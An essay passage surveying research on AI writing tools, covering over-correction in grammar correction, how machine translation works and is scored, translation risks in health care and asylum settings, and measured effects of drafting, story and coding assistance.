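*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), by Ryszard Staruch and colleagues, defines minimal-edit correction as fixing only what is clearly wrong, without improving the fluency of the rest. Specialists call any change a program makes beyond that "over-correction".

Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, measured it on 450 essays by learners with nine first languages. They compared an expert's minimal corrections with those of a specialised program and with GPT-4o mini, a small chatbot model from 2024. They gave the chatbot a request that many people might type: "Improve my English grammar and fix my errors." One Hindi speaker's clause shows the difference:

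| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | most of learners searches online method |
| Expert, and the specialised program | most learners search for an online method |
| Chatbot asked to fix grammar | most learners look for online methods |
| Chatbot asked to rewrite | most turn to online methods |

To compare whole essays, the team counted the word changes needed to turn each version into the expert's. The uncorrected essays needed 13.0 changes per 100 words, which is roughly how much an expert had to change to make the English correct. The specialised program's versions needed 9.7, while the chatbot's needed 26.3, about twice as many as the uncorrected essays. When the team asked the chatbot to rewrite the essays naturally and fluently, the figure rose to 54.2.

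They also had a stronger language model guess each writer's first language. It was right for 88.9% of the original essays and 85.1% of the expert's corrected versions, so most signs of the writer's background survived minimal correction. Its accuracy fell to 64.9% after the chatbot's grammar correction and 28.7% after rewriting. Some writers may be glad to lose those traces, but for a teacher the drop means the chatbot had replaced phrasing as well as errors.

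Correction can also change the meaning. One learner wrote that English "is known as across word where it is not as first the language", perhaps meaning that people across the world know it as a second language. The specialised program left the unclear words alone. The chatbot wrote clearly that English "is referred to as a foreign language when it is not the first language", but this may not be what the learner meant, and someone reading only the chatbot's version would not know to ask.

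*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* has a more serious example. A student had written that because the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model asked to revise for grammar wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The revision kept the conclusion that America is not ready but reversed the reason for it and deleted "perhaps".

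That study is weaker evidence about grammar correction than its summary suggests. In the main experiment, the models were asked to fix the grammar but also received an expert's comments on each essay's content, which gave them a reason to change it. An appendix reports that without the comments, the shift on one measure of change in meaning fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study's "minimal" label is also misleading, because the instruction in that condition was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so the results apply to rewriting.

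Neither study reports how often a request for grammar correction changes what a text claims. Unneeded changes of wording are clearly common when the request is plain. Changes of meaning also happen, but the appendix figures suggest that they are much smaller when the model has only the essay and the request.

Asking a model to "improve" a text, rather than only correct its grammar, can change the writer's style. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked to improve or rewrite the stories, all three models moved 13 measures of style in the same direction. The rewritten stories had fewer contractions, fewer uses of "I" and "my", longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the effect by 32% but did not reverse it.

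Like chatbots, people over-correct. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026), a study of Japanese pupils learning English, cites earlier research showing that correction by hand is slow and inconsistent and often mixes grammar fixes with changes of style. A journal that lets authors hire a human editor already accepts some rewriting, so it would need a reason to refuse the same changes from a program. One possible reason is that an author and a human editor can ask each other about an unclear sentence, whereas a chatbot will often pick a meaning without asking.

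Over-correction is also partly avoidable. In Karpo and Chernodub's tests, telling the models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase raised F0.5 for nearly all of them, but they also missed more real errors, and recall fell by 6 to 22 points. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes another remedy, running the correction several times and keeping only the edits that recur. This helps because models tend to fix a real error the same way each time but may make an optional stylistic change only once.

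### Who gains from correction

These tools are clearly useful to scientists who write in a second language. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 researchers in the environmental sciences about the effort of working in English. According to *Science over language*, an article on language bias in publishing, the survey found that scientists from countries with low English proficiency needed 51% more time to write a paper than native speakers, were 12.5 times as likely to be asked to improve their English, and had papers rejected for language-related reasons 2.6 times as often. The article adds that reviewers and editors often take imperfect English as a sign of poor science.

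These figures measure the size of the handicap, but not how much of it a grammar tool removes. Measuring that would require comparing similar papers submitted with and without correction. Still, a grammar tool should reduce requests to improve the English, and a rule against all machine assistance would leave those scientists to pay for an editor or accept the delay.

The benefit probably also depends on the writer's first language. Mandarin and Japanese have no equivalent of "a" and "the", so their speakers often leave these words out in English. The best system in Labib and colleagues' tests fixed 82% of missing articles and similar words, but only 41% of wrongly chosen nouns, where the right correction depends on what the writer meant.

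Dyslexia makes accurate spelling difficult, and these programs correct spelling better than other errors. The same system fixed 96% of the misspellings in its test essays. That is a good reason to expect dyslexic writers to benefit, but most of the essays came from language learners, so the figure doesn't show how much. A dyslexic native speaker may make different mistakes, such as writing "form" for "from", which a simple spellchecker accepts because "form" is also a word. A fair test would have dyslexic writers do similar tasks with and without the tool, and compare the time they took, the ideas they got down and the errors that remained.

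The people who gain most from grammar correction are often the least able to check the result. A fluent writer will notice that "may" has become "does", but someone who struggles with English, or finds rereading slow, may accept the change because the sentence sounds better.

### Comparing the two versions

A writer, teacher or editor can tell correction from rewriting by putting the two versions side by side, which most word processors can do automatically. The comparison has three steps:

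1. Mark every word that the program replaced, added or removed.
2. Divide the number of marked words by the length of the original. This gives the edit ratio, the share of the text that changed.
3. Read each change and ask whether any claim is different. Numbers, names, negatives, causes and words such as "may" or "perhaps" need the most care.

Here is an invented passage of 30 words from a student's laboratory report:

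> We measured the growth of 40 plants for six week. The plants in the shade was growing slower, but the difference was small and may be due of the watering.

And here are three versions that a program might return.

> **A.** We measured the growth of 40 plants for six weeks. The plants in the shade were growing slower, but the difference was small and may be due to the watering.

> **B.** We measured the growth of 40 plants for six weeks. The plants in the shade were growing slower, but the difference was small and was due to the watering.

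> **C.** We monitored 40 plants over six weeks. Shade significantly slowed their growth, although differences in watering may have contributed.

| Version | Words changed | Edit ratio | Did a claim change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10% | No |
| B | 5 | 17% | Yes: a possible cause became a definite one |
| C | 24 | 80% | Yes: the "small" difference became a significant effect of shade |

Version A is a correction. Version C keeps only six of the original words in place, which is enough to show that it is a rewrite. A busy reader would miss the change in meaning in Version B, which differs from A by two words but states as fact something the student had only suggested.

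The edit ratio is therefore useful for deciding which texts to read closely, but it is a poor rule by itself. A policy that capped changes at 10% of the words would rule out ordinary proofreading for many learners, because the expert in Uluslu and colleagues' study had to change about 13 words in every 100. It would also allow a one-word edit that changed "safe" to "unsafe".

In some texts, the program will rephrase every sentence without changing any claims, which produces a high edit ratio. Whether that matters depends on which part of the work must be the student's. In this laboratory report, the rephrasing would do little harm if the teacher is marking the experiment and the reasoning. Comparing the two versions requires the writer's original, which a detector doesn't have, so anyone who uses a correction tool on work that others will judge should save a copy first.

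## Machine translation: how it works, whom it serves and when a person must check it

A correction program usually leaves most of a writer's words in place, so anyone can compare the two versions and see what changed, but a translation program replaces every word. If the tenant writes to the housing office in Spanish and sends a machine translation, the letter's reliability depends on how well the program preserved the facts and whether anyone checked the translation.

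### One sentence from Spanish to English

Suppose the letter begins, "Nuestro piso lleva dos semanas sin calefacción." Word for word, this is "Our flat carries two weeks without heating", though "piso" can also mean "floor". The older neural translation systems, the kind long used in Google Translate and DeepL, turn it into English in four steps. (The numbers below are invented.)

The program first splits the sentence into word-pieces from a fixed list of perhaps 30,000. Short, common words such as "dos" stay whole, while "calefacción" might become "calef" and "acción". Because the list also includes single letters, the program can spell out an unfamiliar surname or street name.

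The program then encodes the sentence. It represents each piece as a list of several hundred numbers and recalculates each list several times, taking the other pieces into account. The final numbers for "piso" reflect the mention of heating later in the sentence, which makes "flat" a more likely translation than "floor". The numbers for "lleva" reflect the mention of two weeks after it, so the program treats it as a verb of duration.

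The program then writes the English one piece at a time. Before each piece it works out which parts of the Spanish matter most, a calculation that engineers call attention. It gives each source piece a relevance score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Just before it writes "flat", the weights might look like this, with the pieces of each word added together:

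| Nuestro | piso | lleva | dos | semanas | sin | calefacción |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

It blends the encoded pieces in these proportions, so at this point it works mostly from "piso". At the end of the English sentence, it will give most of the weight to "dos semanas", which is in the middle of the Spanish one. This lets the program change the word order.

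The last step is choosing the output. The program gives every possible next piece a probability, as a language model does, but each probability also depends on the Spanish sentence. Many systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and compares them as they grow. After "Our flat has", the word "been" might have a probability of 0.6 and "had" only 0.3. But "been without heating" has a combined probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.19, while "had no heating" has 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.22. The program keeps the second and ends with "Our flat has had no heating for two weeks."

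Machine translation programs learn from large collections of sentences paired with human translations, so, as *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* notes, they do best in languages that have many such pairs. They do not check that every fact in the source appears in the translation, so they can skip a word or add a likely one and still produce a smooth sentence.

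### Translation by instruction

A general language model usually has no separate encoder. It translates the same way it edits, by continuing from an instruction and the original text. It learned mainly from ordinary text in many languages, and paired translations were only part of its training data.

Language models have taken over much of machine translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual comparison, and most teams that entered in 2025 built their systems on language models. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, concluded that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below language models on every task, but this is true only of the best language models. In the full results for Estonian, an online translation service listed anonymously scored 60.2, ahead of Claude 4 at 53.0.

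In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) translated texts by prompting models, without training any for the task. They asked a model to translate a text, then asked it seven more times to translate it again "to make it better". Another model compared the eight versions in pairs and picked the one that won most often.

A translation model that follows instructions can be told to do more than translate. The WMT (2026) competition deliberately tested this, telling entrants that their systems might have to turn a slangy post into formal prose in another language. This is useful for a business letter, but a user can also ask the same tool to translate a text and make it more convincing, which, unlike translation alone, changes the author's argument.

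### Scoring a translation

The best-known automatic score, BLEU, counts how many of a translation's single words, pairs, and runs of three and four words also appear in a human translation of the same text:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of pairs, and so on, and the length penalty lowers the score of a translation shorter than the human one. Suppose the human version is "Our flat has had no heating for two weeks":

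| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We have been without heating for two weeks | 4/8 | 3/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 31 |
| Our flat has had heating for two weeks | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 61 |

The second translation says the opposite of what the tenant wrote and scores twice as high.

Learned scores such as COMET were meant to fix this. COMET is a neural network trained on people's ratings of translations to predict the rating a person would give, so it can treat "without heating" and "no heating" as equivalent. Some versions need only the source and the translation. These scores fail in other ways. In the 2025 competition, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first for Egyptian Arabic on a ranking that combined several automatic scores. Human judges gave GPT-4.1 77.0 out of 100 but Shy-hunyuan-MT only 3.2, probably because it wrote Modern Standard Arabic,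 the formal written language, instead of Egyptian.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same fault in a system that used automatic scores to choose the best of up to 26 translations for each of 3,277 documents. For 145 documents, the chosen translation was in the wrong language. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The Russian was fluent, and the scores did not penalise a translation for being in the wrong language.

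Language models now judge translations better than older learned scores do, but they are still unreliable. Wu and colleagues gave several scoring methods eight human-rated translations of each text and measured how often each method picked the best one. For Chinese, the older scores picked it 14% to 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. GPT-5.4, comparing the translations two at a time, picked it 22% of the time for Chinese and about 36% for Russian. An institution can use such scores to choose between translation products, because errors average out over thousands of sentences, but it can't use them to certify that one patient's instructions are right.

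For that reason, WMT's final rankings rely on people. Professional translators read the source beside the translation, highlight each error, mark it as minor or major, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. In a more detailed version, they also label the type of error, and a formula calculates the score.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

For the 2025 competition, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, deliberately picked difficult material where they could, including opinion columns, social media threads and automatic transcripts of speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, and in 10 of those it matched or beat the human translation. These are some of the scores for translation out of English:

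| Into | Best machine score | Claude 4 | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 94.2 | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| Bhojpuri (India and Nepal) | 94.9 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 79.3 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 53.0 | 83.1 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 55.7 | 78.5 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 47.8 | 87.5 |
| Maasai (Kenya) | 9.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |

Different people judged each language, so scores are best compared within each language. Claude 4 scored between 4 and 8 points below the best system for Serbian, Russian and Japanese, and 30 points below it for Icelandic. The tool that people or their hospital use therefore matters much more for speakers of smaller languages.

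Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai translations largely unusable and say that the systems often produced Swahili instead. But the professional human translation also scored below 10, and the Maasai judges agreed with one another less than the judges for any other language did, so the low scores may partly reflect a problem with the judging.

Professionals wrote the human translations, but without the repeated checking that a sworn or published translation gets, so "better than human" here means better than a competent translator's ordinary work. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result from a second round of judging on texts from the 2024 competition, which put machine systems ahead of the human version on accuracy.

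Newer models have narrowed the gap between large and small languages, at least on automatic measures. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) used two language models to score translations between English and other languages, out of 100:

| System | Widely used languages | 64 languages with less data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 |
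| Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model | 84.9 | 59.1 |

The strongest models show little or no gap, while a familiar translation service loses 10 points and a small open model loses 26. The test sentences have been public since 2022, so the models may have trained on some of them. The scores also come from automatic judges. I would trust the differences between systems more than the scores of 90 or above.

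Human judges at the 2026 competition also found large differences between systems. Kanojia and colleagues entered translations selected from the output of seven models. Their entry matched the strongest competitors where their method chose a leading commercial model's translation, but fell up to 17 points behind where it chose another model's.

### Patients who go home with instructions in English

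Hospitals have studied the benefits and risks of machine translation more closely than most institutions. More than 25 million patients in the United States prefer a language other than English, according to *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, and hospitals rarely translate their discharge instructions in time. These instructions tell patients which medicines to take at home and when to come back. Without machine translation, many patients would realistically be left with instructions they can't read.

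Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, compared machine and professional translations of 148 sections from 34 sets of discharge instructions that a hospital had issued. They tested whether the machine versions were "noninferior", meaning no worse than the professional ones by more than a margin fixed in advance. The Spanish versions were noninferior on some aspects of quality. The Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali versions were consistently worse than the professional ones.

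In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues had Claude Sonnet translate 100 sets of instructions into Spanish. Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged the translations accurate. Together the two studies provide reasonable support for machine translation into Spanish, but they give no reason to assume that the same program is as safe in Somali. Both tested models that companies have since replaced, so a hospital would need to repeat the comparison with its current tool and its own patients' languages.

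Other uses can tolerate different amounts of error. A researcher who can't read Japanese can use a rough translation to judge whether a paper is relevant, then pay a translator for the two pages that matter. A benefits office can ask a claimant to clarify a strange sentence. Someone reading a flood warning has no time to do either, so an emergency service would do well to have its standard warnings translated and checked in advance, leaving only street names and times to fill in.

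### Lost facts, added facts and wrong people

The most serious errors often appear in translations that read well. When Tencent's team examined 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model, it found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them. In 21.2%, the model had added or omitted something. The newer model reduced that second group by 74%, which would leave about one translation in 18 with such an error. This is a large improvement, but a clinic that sends 200 translated letters a week could still expect about 11 with something missing or added, if its letters resembled Tencent's samples.

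Some additions come from differences between languages. A reviewer writing in English can say "I was disappointed" without revealing their gender, but in Russian and Serbian the past tense usually has to show it. A test in the 2025 competition checked which gender programs used when translating 1,000 product reviews. Most systems used masculine forms more often, and none used feminine forms more often overall.

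A translation program's wrong guess may only be irritating in a product review, but in an asylum claim it could lead to someone being refused protection. Suppose a woman's written statement in Spanish includes "Salió antes de los disparos". The sentence means that someone left before the shooting, and Spanish lets her omit who. The program has to supply "he", "she" or "it". If she meant her brother and the program writes "she", an official who compares the statement with her interview may think she has changed her story about who left. The English sentence is fluent, so the official has no reason to suspect the translation.

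Translation errors can also accumulate on public websites. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, a September 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, describes how Kenneth Wehr, a German who took over managing the Greenlandic Wikipedia, deleted almost everything in it. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed to the site in two decades. Much of the other content came from people who used translation programs and could not tell that the result was nonsense. Volunteers working on Wikipedia editions in four African languages told the magazine that an estimated 40% to 60% of the pages in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and found machine-translated passages in more than two-thirds of pages longer than a few sentences.

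These are estimates, but the reason for concern is clear. Wikipedia is sometimes the largest body of online text in a small language, and companies train their models on it. A model trained on bad translations then produces bad Greenlandic, which its users paste back into Wikipedia. In a large language, the quantity of good text protects speakers from this problem.

The people who posted those pages probably meant well, but they could not read what they were publishing, and almost no one who could have stopped them could read it either.

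### What a reviewer can catch

A reviewer who knows both languages and has the source text can catch a dropped "no", a changed dose or a sentence about the wrong person. Someone who reads only the translation will mostly catch garbled text, which good programs now seldom produce.

Even qualified reviewers are inconsistent when asked for a general opinion. Tencent had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for the same translation typically differed by about 16 points out of 100, and they agreed with an expert-revised standard only 55% of the time on which of two translations was better. A researcher who rechecked some of the Serbian results from WMT's 2025 competition found that the judges had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. So a clinic should give its reviewer a specific task, such as comparing every medicine,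 number, date, negative and warning with the original.

A second program can act as the reviewer only if it is used with similar care. Kanojia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to repair their chosen translations, some of which were in the wrong language. With their first instructions, it rewrote 99.5% of the documents and still left 21 in the wrong language. It did much better once the researchers named the target language, warned against confusing it with a neighbouring one, and asked for minimal edits.

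Some evidence suggests that a person and a machine translate better together than either does alone. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an automatic judge to rank the 2026 entries in each language. Machine drafts that people had corrected had an average rank of 1.3, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. Because an automatic judge may be biased, the researchers left it to the official human evaluation to determine whether the corrected drafts were really that much better.

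### The American rule for health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A regulation under it, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2024, says when those programmes must have a machine translation reviewed. The text on eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, requires review by a qualified human translator if any one of these conditions holds:

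- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The rule still read this way in July 2026. A federal court has struck down some provisions of the 2024 regulation, but IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) reports that those concerned gender identity. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* notes that HHS declined to require review of every machine translation, or to make hospitals tell patients when they use one. The practical difference may be small, since the same analysis concludes that most documents in a health-care setting probably meet at least one condition. Discharge instructions surely do, though a notice about parking might not.

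HHS justified the requirement with a review of earlier research. Every study in that review had found error rates too high for use in health settings, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. The newer Spanish results weaken that argument, but only for Spanish. One way to relax the rule would be to let a hospital skip human review wherever its own tests show that the program matches its translators.

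I find the present rule easier to defend than that proposal, mainly because it doesn't go out of date with each new model and patients can't check the text themselves. The rule is a problem for a patient who leaves at two in the morning, when no Somali translator is available. The same regulation requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter when interpretation is needed, so someone can at least go through the instructions aloud over the phone, but the patient still has nothing to reread at home the next day.

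### Whose text a translation is

The edit ratio can't help judge a translation, because the original and the translation share almost no words. The program produced every English word in the tenant's letter, but the tenant decided what to say and can answer for it, just as a novelist answers for a book translated by someone else. Detection adds little here, and *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) found that language models asked to spot machine translation rarely flagged fluent examples.

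The novelist comparison fails in a Spanish class or a translator's paid assignment, because the student or translator is supposed to choose the words. If an author asks for a translation that is also more persuasive, it may include arguments they never made. An author can also take responsibility for a translation they can't read, which leaves errors that nobody has seen.

Who should check a translation therefore depends on who chose the tool and who would be harmed by a mistake. When a hospital translates for a patient, the hospital chooses the program and the patient bears the harm, so the hospital should check the translation. A tenant who translates a complaint bears the risk of a mistake and may have no one to ask for help. An office that refused such letters, or demanded a certified translation of each, would mostly receive complaints from people who already write good English. It would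 do better to ask the tenant to attach the Spanish original, so that a bilingual colleague can check the sentence a decision depends on.

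## Help with drafting, fiction and program code: measured benefits and costs

A grammar checker or a translation program works on a text that already exists. Drafting tools can start before a person has decided what to say, so they may supply content as well as wording. How much they supply depends on the kind of help:

| Kind of help | What the person provides | What the program provides |
|---|---|---|
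| Completing a phrase | The sentence so far | The next few words |
| Suggesting ideas | A topic, and later the text itself | A plot, an argument or an angle |
| Drafting from notes | Facts and decisions in rough form | The sentences and their order |
| Reworking tone | A finished text | A politer, shorter or firmer version |
| Completing code | The code so far | The rest of a line or a short function |
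| Coding agent | A description of the change | All the new code, often in many files |

Some of these uses fall between assisted writing and fully generated text. If a novelist takes a plot from a chatbot but writes every sentence herself, a detector that examines wording has nothing to detect. A manager who dictates eight facts and has a program write the memo supplies the content but not the wording.

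### Professional writing

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 marketers, managers, grant writers and other professionals two writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as a press release or a delicate email (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated program, so that both groups had to complete a sign-up. People in the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

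The second task took the group without ChatGPT 27 minutes on average. The group with access took 11 minutes (40%) less, and its grades were 18% higher. With ChatGPT, people who had low grades on the first task worked better and faster, while those who had high grades only worked faster. As a result, it was harder to judge a writer from a grade. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.

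These benefits come mostly from fully generated text. A third of the people with access submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. About half reported editing it, but they worked for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and those who spent longer did not get better grades. Their texts scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. An employer who allows drafting help to save time should therefore expect much of the saving to come from text that staff have barely edited.

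Noy and Zhang chose tasks that required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company, and they expected smaller gains in real jobs. Other results support that expectation. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a study of customer-support staff in which productivity rose by 14% to 15% on average, and by 34% among novices. In the short-story experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, people with GPT-5 mini, a much newer model than the one Noy and Zhang tested, wrote for 18.6 minutes, only a tenth less than the 20.6 minutes for people without it. A time limit may have hidden part of the difference, and writing a story involves more decisions than writing a press release.

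The finding that AI narrows the gap between workers may not extend to harder tasks. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but when they carried out the tasks, people from distant fields did 13% worse than experts. The gap may have shrunk so much in Noy and Zhang's study because the tasks were short enough for a chatbot to complete alone.

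### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Then 600 readers rated the stories without knowing that some writers could use AI.

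Stories from the group with up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those from people working alone, and 9.0% higher for "usefulness", which meant roughly how suitable they were for their audience and for publication. The gains went to writers who had scored low on a word test of creativity, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar the stories were. A model turned each story into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers designed so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For two stories with lists a and b, the similarity is

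similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, or 100 on the scale that Doshi and Hauser used. They compared each story with the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are larger than they look, because the scores of the people working alone spanned only 8.1 points. So each writer could gain from the ideas while readers got a narrower range of stories.

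Later work has confirmed that machine-generated texts tend to resemble one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that product ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than human ideas in all five datasets it examined. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along a chain in which one contributor planned, the next wrote, and others reviewed and revised. Readers gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. But diversity, calculated as 1 minus the average similarity, was 0.19 for the AI stories and 0.53 for the human ones. Two separate AI chains given the same prompt both wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for a lost daughter.

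Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by 2026, but newer models alone do not seem to remove the problem. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found that newer models given basic instructions were not notably better than older ones. More detailed instructions helped. When the researchers gave the model an individual author's biography for each text, which few people asking a chatbot for a story will do, the average similarity among texts modelled on prize-nominated fiction fell from 0.682 to 0.580. Within genres, the machine texts were on average more varied than the human ones, though they still differed from them in other ways.

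People can also restore variety by changing what the machine gives them. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, the chatbot's full drafts were very similar, and many began with a phrase such as "I woke up". After participants edited the drafts and asked for changes, their final stories were much closer in variety to those of people writing alone. The researchers also promised some participants a bonus for originality and others one for quality. When 400 people wrote a camera advertisement, the originality bonus produced more varied texts. In the story experiment, with 200 people, it was also associated with more variety, but the difference could have been due to chance. Neither bonus restored all the variety of unaided writing, and people with more experience of AI relied more heavily on its suggestions.

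It also matters at what stage a person contributes. When Li and colleagues put one human planner at the start of an otherwise all-AI chain, diversity rose and creativity stayed at the AI level. Human revisers also raised diversity, but creativity fell. A teacher worried about getting thirty similar stories could ask pupils to plan by hand before they open a chatbot, and give marks for originality. A detector would help little, because the problem is that the stories are too alike, and in Doshi and Hauser's experiment people had written the sentences themselves.

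### Typing by eye movement

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually takes away the ability to move, and many people with it eventually type by looking at letters on a screen while a camera tracks their eyes. They usually type fewer than 10 words a minute, while English speech can reach 190. Ordinary word prediction helps only a little, because it suggests a word or two at a time and the user must keep checking the suggestions.

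Google's SpeakFaster, which Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, predicts whole sentences instead:

1. The user types the first letter of each word, such as "ishpitb".
2. A language model reads these letters together with the conversation so far and offers up to five sentences. One might be "I saw him play in the bedroom".
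3. If the right sentence is there, the user selects it and the computer speaks it aloud.
4. If it is missing, the user spells out part of a word, such as "bedr", and the model tries again. If only one word is wrong, say "backyard" for "bedroom", the user can select that word and choose a replacement.

The example takes seven letters and one selection, while typing it in full takes 29 characters. In a simulation, SpeakFaster saved about 66% of keystrokes, compared with 48% for a conventional predictive keyboard. Two men with ALS then tested it against their usual eye-typing keyboard, which also predicted words:

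| User and conversation | Usual keyboard, words per minute | SpeakFaster, words per minute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user, scripted | 4.05 | 6.54 | 61% |
| First user, own words | 4.37 | 6.38 | 46% |
| Second user, own words | 8.1 | 10.4 | 29% |

The 46% gain rests on few sentences and could be chance. The second user's figures compare six months of everyday conversation with 27 phrases in test dialogues, so they are not fully comparable either. But a separate test with 19 people who typed by hand makes the reason for the gains clear. With suggestions, they were no faster overall and about 10% slower when they used their own words. A key press took them only about half a second, so reading five suggested sentences took more time than it saved, whereas each keystroke took the first eye typist several seconds.

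*Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* describes a similar approach for people who can only blink. Ten participants typed short requests, such as one to change body position, 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast as with three other methods. A language model corrected their spelling and spacing.

Like the tenant with the translated letter, a SpeakFaster user decides what to say. The user also gives the first letter of every word and approves the sentence before anyone hears it. A tired user may accept an inexact word, such as "backyard", because another correction takes too long. A doctor who needs the exact word should ask the user to confirm it, as with any hurried message.

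These results may not carry over to people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Both men in the SpeakFaster study could read and judge the suggestions normally, but aphasia can make reading difficult. Someone with aphasia who enters "daughter, hospital, Tuesday" and lets a program build the sentence may be unable to tell whether it guessed correctly. A dyslexic writer might dictate notes, have a program draft from them, and check the draft by listening to it read aloud.

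### Program code before and after agents

Early coding assistants suggested the next line while a programmer typed. A coding agent combines a language model with software that lets the model search a project's files, change them, run the program, read the error messages and try again. The programmer describes the change at the start and reviews it at the end. According to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), agents became mainstream after Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025.

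Experiments with early coding assistants mostly found that they saved time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, traces the most repeated figure, 55% faster, to a two-hour exercise in which GitHub's own researchers had 95 developers build a small web server. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated a time saving of about 21% in a trial with 96 Google engineers, with a wide margin of error. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a trial with 4,867 developers at three companies found an average gain of 26%, which went mainly to junior staff.

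METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, then found the opposite for experts. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

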